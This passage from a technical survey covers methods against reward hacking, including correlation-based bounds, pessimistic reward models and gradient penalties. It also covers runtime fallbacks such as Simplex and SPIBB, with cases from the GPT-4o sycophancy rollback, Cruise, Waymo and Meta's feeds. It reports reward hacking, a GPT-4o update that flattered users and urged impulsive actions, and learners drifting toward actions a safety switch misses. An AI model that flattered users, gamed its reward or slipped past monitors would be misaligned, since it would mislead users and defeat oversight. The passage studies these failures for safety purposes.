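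Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy that does best in the worst case. If m is the policy's average proxy score after rescaling, its gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

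r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

The earlier bound treats the whole change in the policy as a source of risk. But part of the change, m², simply follows the proxy, and the correlation already fixes how true reward responds to that part. Only the remainder, χ² − m², can do unexpected harm. For the 95–5 policy in the three-answer example, the new bound raises the guaranteed acceptability from 0.834 to 0.875, which is exactly what the policy achieves. (With only three answers, just two true rewards fit the known mean, variance and correlation, and the actual one is the worse of them.)

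On the same five tasks, this method had better worst-case returns than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, with similar true reward. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did even better in worst cases of that form. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features the designers had left out.

If the reference policy never visits a situation, its data place no limit on how bad that situation could be. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method sometimes entered such situations anyway, because its discriminator was trained too little to detect them. More training greatly reduced these visits. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator flagged no unvisited situations, either because there were none or because it failed to detect them.

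The new method still requires a value of r. The researchers tried several for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This selection doesn't use the true reward, but the worst case is only as bad as the assumed r allows. If a designer assumes 0.9 when the real correlation is 0.3, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### A pessimistic reward model

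The methods so far keep the proxy and restrict the policy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead change the proxy so that the policy needs no restriction. They first train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons, then repeatedly use best-of-64 sampling to find answers it scores highly and lower those scores relative to the scores of the reference policy's answers. The model must still predict the human comparisons, so this training can lower only the scores that the data don't support.

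They tested this by having a one-billion-parameter model summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. It rated the reference policy's summary better 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

With the pessimistic reward model, the KL penalty lowered performance. The policy trained without the penalty was 114 nats from the reference policy, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary reward model with a penalty. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't necessarily mean reward hacking. But the best result, 40.8%, was only slightly above the 40.2% from the usual method. A method with a built-in chi-squared penalty reached 39.2%. The pessimistic model's advantage was clearer on writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3,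 compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty.

The method doesn't need r, but its guarantee requires some reward model of the chosen kind to represent the true reward exactly. Even then, the method is only guaranteed to do about as well as best-of-n policies whose answers the comparison data cover, so it may miss the best possible answers if people have never compared anything like them.

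### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) assume that similar answers have similar true value. If the proxy score changes sharply between two similar answers, as when odd formatting raises a judge's score, the proxy is probably wrong about at least one of them. They therefore penalize the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average score changes as training adjusts the model. This steers training toward flatter regions, where the proxy should be more accurate.

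The table shows how often models of three sizes beat reference answers to general instructions, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

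The difference was larger when a small language model judged answers to grade-school maths problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy. Training without a penalty reduced this to 1.9%, training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5%, and training with the gradient penalty raised it to 67.8%.

The researchers also offer a new explanation for why resetting the reference policy can help. In theory, repeated resets lead to the same best policy as a single, weaker KL penalty, but in a summarization experiment no single penalty matched the resets. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank once the score levelled off, and the reward model's errors shrank with it. Training past that point before the next reset apparently led the model to a region where the reward model was more accurate. With resets, a one-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%,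 but another model did no better, winning 82.0% of the time with them and 82.5% without.

The theory assumes continuous actions, but language models choose among discrete tokens, so the evidence for the gradient penalty is mainly experimental. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy can be wrong even in flat regions. For example, a reward model that steadily gives higher scores to longer answers has no sharp peak for the penalty to avoid.

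### When the proxy carries little information

If the proxy is nearly useless, a safe method should return to the reference policy. An ordinary KL penalty doesn't quite ensure this. Close to the reference policy, the penalty grows with the square of the change, while the proxy score grows in proportion to the change. A small enough step toward a higher score therefore always raises the score by more than the penalty, even if the score is noise.

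The square root in the correlation-based methods removes this effect, because √χ² grows in proportion to the change. If r is zero, no policy does better than the reference policy under either objective. Both objectives can also favor exact imitation when r is positive. Suppose 90% of the variance in a chatbot's proxy score comes from differences between prompts, which the model can't control, and 10% from differences between answers to the same prompt. Both objectives then leave the reference policy unchanged unless r exceeds about 0.95. This can be too cautious, since Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are cases where a better policy exists but their bound never rises above zero.

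Pessimistic reward models and gradient penalties don't have this fallback. If the comparisons contain no information, a pessimistic reward model can meet its objective by giving every answer the same score, which doesn't favor the reference policy over any other. A gradient penalty can slow training or change its direction, but it doesn't pull the system back toward the starting model because it doesn't measure distance from that model.

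## Returning to a default while a system is in use

A penalty for leaving the reference policy shapes a system before anyone uses it. A designer can also let an optimized system run freely and switch to a simple default when something is about to go wrong. The switch can be automatic or a human decision, as when a company withdraws an update.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers use automatic hand-overs for machines whose best controllers are too complex to verify. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes one such design, the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively. A decision module monitors the machine and passes control to the safety controller if the machine is about to become unsafe.

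The safety controller can be very crude. It often just halts the machine (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

The system has to switch to its safety controller before anything has gone wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable ones, from which the safety controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. A cart moving at 10 metres per second toward a wall 5 metres away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything. But if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so the state isn't recoverable.

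Switching at exactly 10 metres would also be too late if the decision module checks only every tenth of a second. If the complex controller can accelerate the cart at 2 metres per second squared, the cart could travel another metre and reach 10.2 metres per second before the next check, which raises its stopping distance to 10.4 metres. The module therefore has to switch at about 11.4 metres.

A wider margin is safer but switches to the weaker controller more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) points out that the quality of the switch depends on how well designers know which states are recoverable. The guarantee also requires the fallback to keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes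 the decision module or the safety controller, the machine loses its protection.

Some newer designs use a learned component to switch between the default and the learned policy. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) starts with a fallback that provably reaches a goal, such as balancing a pendulum upright, but does so inefficiently. At each step, a wrapper chooses between this fallback and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The choice depends on a random draw and on the learned policy's critic, a network that estimates future reward. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that the combined system still reaches the goal. But the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent dangerous states on the way there. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the critic has the same flaw, so it is an unreliable way to tell when the learned policy is doing harm.

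### Copying the default where data are scarce

Simplex hands over the whole machine, but a policy can also return to the default for individual choices. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, train a policy on a fixed log of the default's past behaviour. Their method, SPIBB, treats each situation as follows:

1. It counts how often each action appears in the log for that situation.
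2. If an action appears fewer than N times, it gets exactly the probability it has under the default.
3. All the remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

The table shows a made-up situation with N = 10.

| Action | Probability under the default | Times in the log | Estimated value | Ordinary learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
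| B | 0.45 | 46 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.05 |

The ordinary learner always chooses action C, even though C's high estimate rests on only four observations and may be an instance of the optimizer's curse. SPIBB chooses C as rarely as before and improves the choice between A and B.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the default by no more than

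ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × log(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − (estimated gain over the default).

Here S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, V is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Raising N reduces the first term but lets the method change fewer actions.

This bound is extremely loose. One of the paper's tests uses a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where V = 1 and γ = 0.95. With δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term is about 128, although total reward can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data needed for a full guarantee as substantial and presents SPIBB as a practical alternative. The case for SPIBB therefore depends mainly on experiments.

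On the grid, the default scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues ran the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating a log and training policies on it. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the default on average, but fairly often it produced a disastrous policy, even with large logs, because some actions appeared only once or twice. SPIBB matched or beat the default even in its worst 1% of runs, except that it did slightly worse when the log was very small and N was low. In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary learning did worse than the default on average. SPIBB beat the default on average when N was at least 1, and in its worst 10% of runs when N was at least 8.

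On randomly generated problems with a default only slightly better than acting at random, ordinary learning was safe and outperformed SPIBB, which was too cautious when there was little logged data. When the default was nearly optimal, only SPIBB was safe.

SPIBB protects against estimation error but not against a wrong objective. If the log records clicks, SPIBB will replace a newest-first feed with an engagement ranking once it has enough click data. *SNPL* (2025) describes a method that tests candidate policies against several "guardrail" measures and returns the default if none passes. Including users' survey answers among the guardrails could help a platform protect against a wrong objective.

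### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and returned to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The earlier version had itself been trained with reinforcement learning on many reward signals, so it was a default only in the sense of a trusted starting point.

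OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. They included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably contributed because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI acknowledged having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

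Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI gave the evaluations and the trial more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

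The user trial was not an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the update. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to get good ratings in a trial.

The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had recognized the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

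The earlier version was a practical fallback because many people had already used it. A language model without any such training mostly just continues text, so it would have been a poor replacement for a chat assistant. But the earlier version already tended toward sycophancy, and the update made this worse. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

### Fallbacks that failed on the road

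Self-driving cars have fallbacks for collisions and for situations they can't interpret. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the fault to the software that detected collisions and selected the car's response. Depending on the collision, the software made the car either pull out of traffic or stay where it was. In this case, it misclassified the crash as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

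*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing of the crash from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. It stopped early only because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, which triggered a second fallback. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Such manoeuvres aim for a stopped state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move again so soon after stopping.

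The official accounts agree that the pullover caused the dragging, but Cruise didn't clearly tell regulators about the dragging at first. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise relied on a video to show officials what had happened, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

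Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. The company corrected the software so that a car in the same circumstances would stay still.

Waymo's cars later had the opposite problem, staying still when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

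Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which covers stops of at least two minutes from which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

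The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. The two accounts agree more closely on how many cars people had to retrieve. SFCTA reports at least 63, just under 4% of 1,593.

SFCTA also describes consequences that are missing from Waymo's filing. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

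Asking a person for help, as Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator does, works well when requests are rare and arrive independently. But a power cut can leave hundreds of self-driving cars needing help at the same time. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes.

Waymo introduced these confirmations when it first deployed its cars and has since begun adapting them to its present scale. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now tell its cars about a regional power cut so that they cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation. But at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't judge how large a surge in requests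 it could handle.

### A legal right to an unprofiled feed

In these cases, a machine or a company decided when to use the fallback. The EU's Digital Services Act gives that decision to users. Article 38 requires a feed without profiling, and Article 27(3) covers how users choose between feeds. The law doesn't require platforms to make the unprofiled feed the preset one.

Facebook and Instagram already offered a chronological feed, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that both apps switched back to the profiled feed after the user closed them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found in preliminary proceedings that Meta was breaking both articles.

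*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Users have to take active steps to choose an unprofiled feed, and they don't deliberately reverse that choice by moving to another part of the app. Making them choose "again and again" causes choice fatigue and infringes their autonomy. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to make the same choice about 300 times a month.

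The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when the user changes section or reopens the app, and to make the unprofiled option easier to find. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The orders concerned how users reach and keep the existing feed. They did not require Meta to create a new one, though the headline of Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) might suggest that they did.

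Meta introduced the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta had stopped contesting the finding of a breach in that appeal, but it still disagrees with the finding and plans to challenge it in full proceedings.

In May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. At the end of July, Fabbri wrote that the court had not yet ruled and that the European Commission had not issued guidance on how platforms should offer the choice. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law. For now, the orders protect only users in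 the Netherlands.

A lasting choice helps users less if the unprofiled feed still carries the effects of past ranking, as it does on X, or lacks features they want. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost direct access to features such as direct messages. The appeal court didn't decide whether this was lawful because the group hadn't made a specific claim about it.

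### What a fallback needs

A fallback has to behave tolerably in the situations where it takes over. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, and waiting for confirmation is sensible at a single dark junction, but the cars also did these things in other situations. A fallback can also be triggered by false alarms. Suppose one trip in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99% of dangerous trips but also reacts to 1% of the others. In a million trips, it will trigger the fallback correctly 99 times and unnecessarily 9,999 times. About 99% of hand-overs will happen on ordinary trips, so designers have to test the fallback on those as well as in emergencies.

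The switch also has to happen at the right time, which isn't always as soon as possible. The Cruise car should have waited for its remote staff, whereas a cart 11 metres from a wall has to switch immediately. A chatbot's developer can restore an old model in a day, but that doesn't undo the effects of advice people have already followed. Early detection is therefore very important, and OpenAI plans to let volunteers try some updates before release.

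The optimizer should not be able to influence the switch to the default. A measured distance to a wall is harder to distort than a learned estimate of future reward or a count of thumbs-up ratings. Training can also teach the learner to propose actions that the switch fails to catch. Malaniya and colleagues describe a method called SAILR, which replaces an action if its estimated future risk is too far above that of a backup policy, and penalizes the learner for proposing it. If the estimates are good, the learner will propose fewer dangerous actions. If they miss some dangerous actions, the learner is not penalized for those and may shift toward them. Operators can also have a reason to weaken a fallback. Bits of Freedom argues that Meta benefits from steering users to the profiled feed because it can show them more targeted ads there.

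A fallback should stay in place until the reason for using it has gone. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller regains control only when the machine is safe and stable. A stricter limit for switching back also keeps the system from alternating rapidly between controllers. For example, the cart could start braking 11.4 metres from the wall and return to its complex controller only when the wall is at least 15 metres away. When a user has chosen the default, it should stay until the user decides otherwise, and reopening an app doesn't show that they have. After a company withdraws an update, the fallback should stay until a test that could have detected the fault shows that a new version doesn't have it. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, but such a test would have to measure more than whether users like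 the answers.
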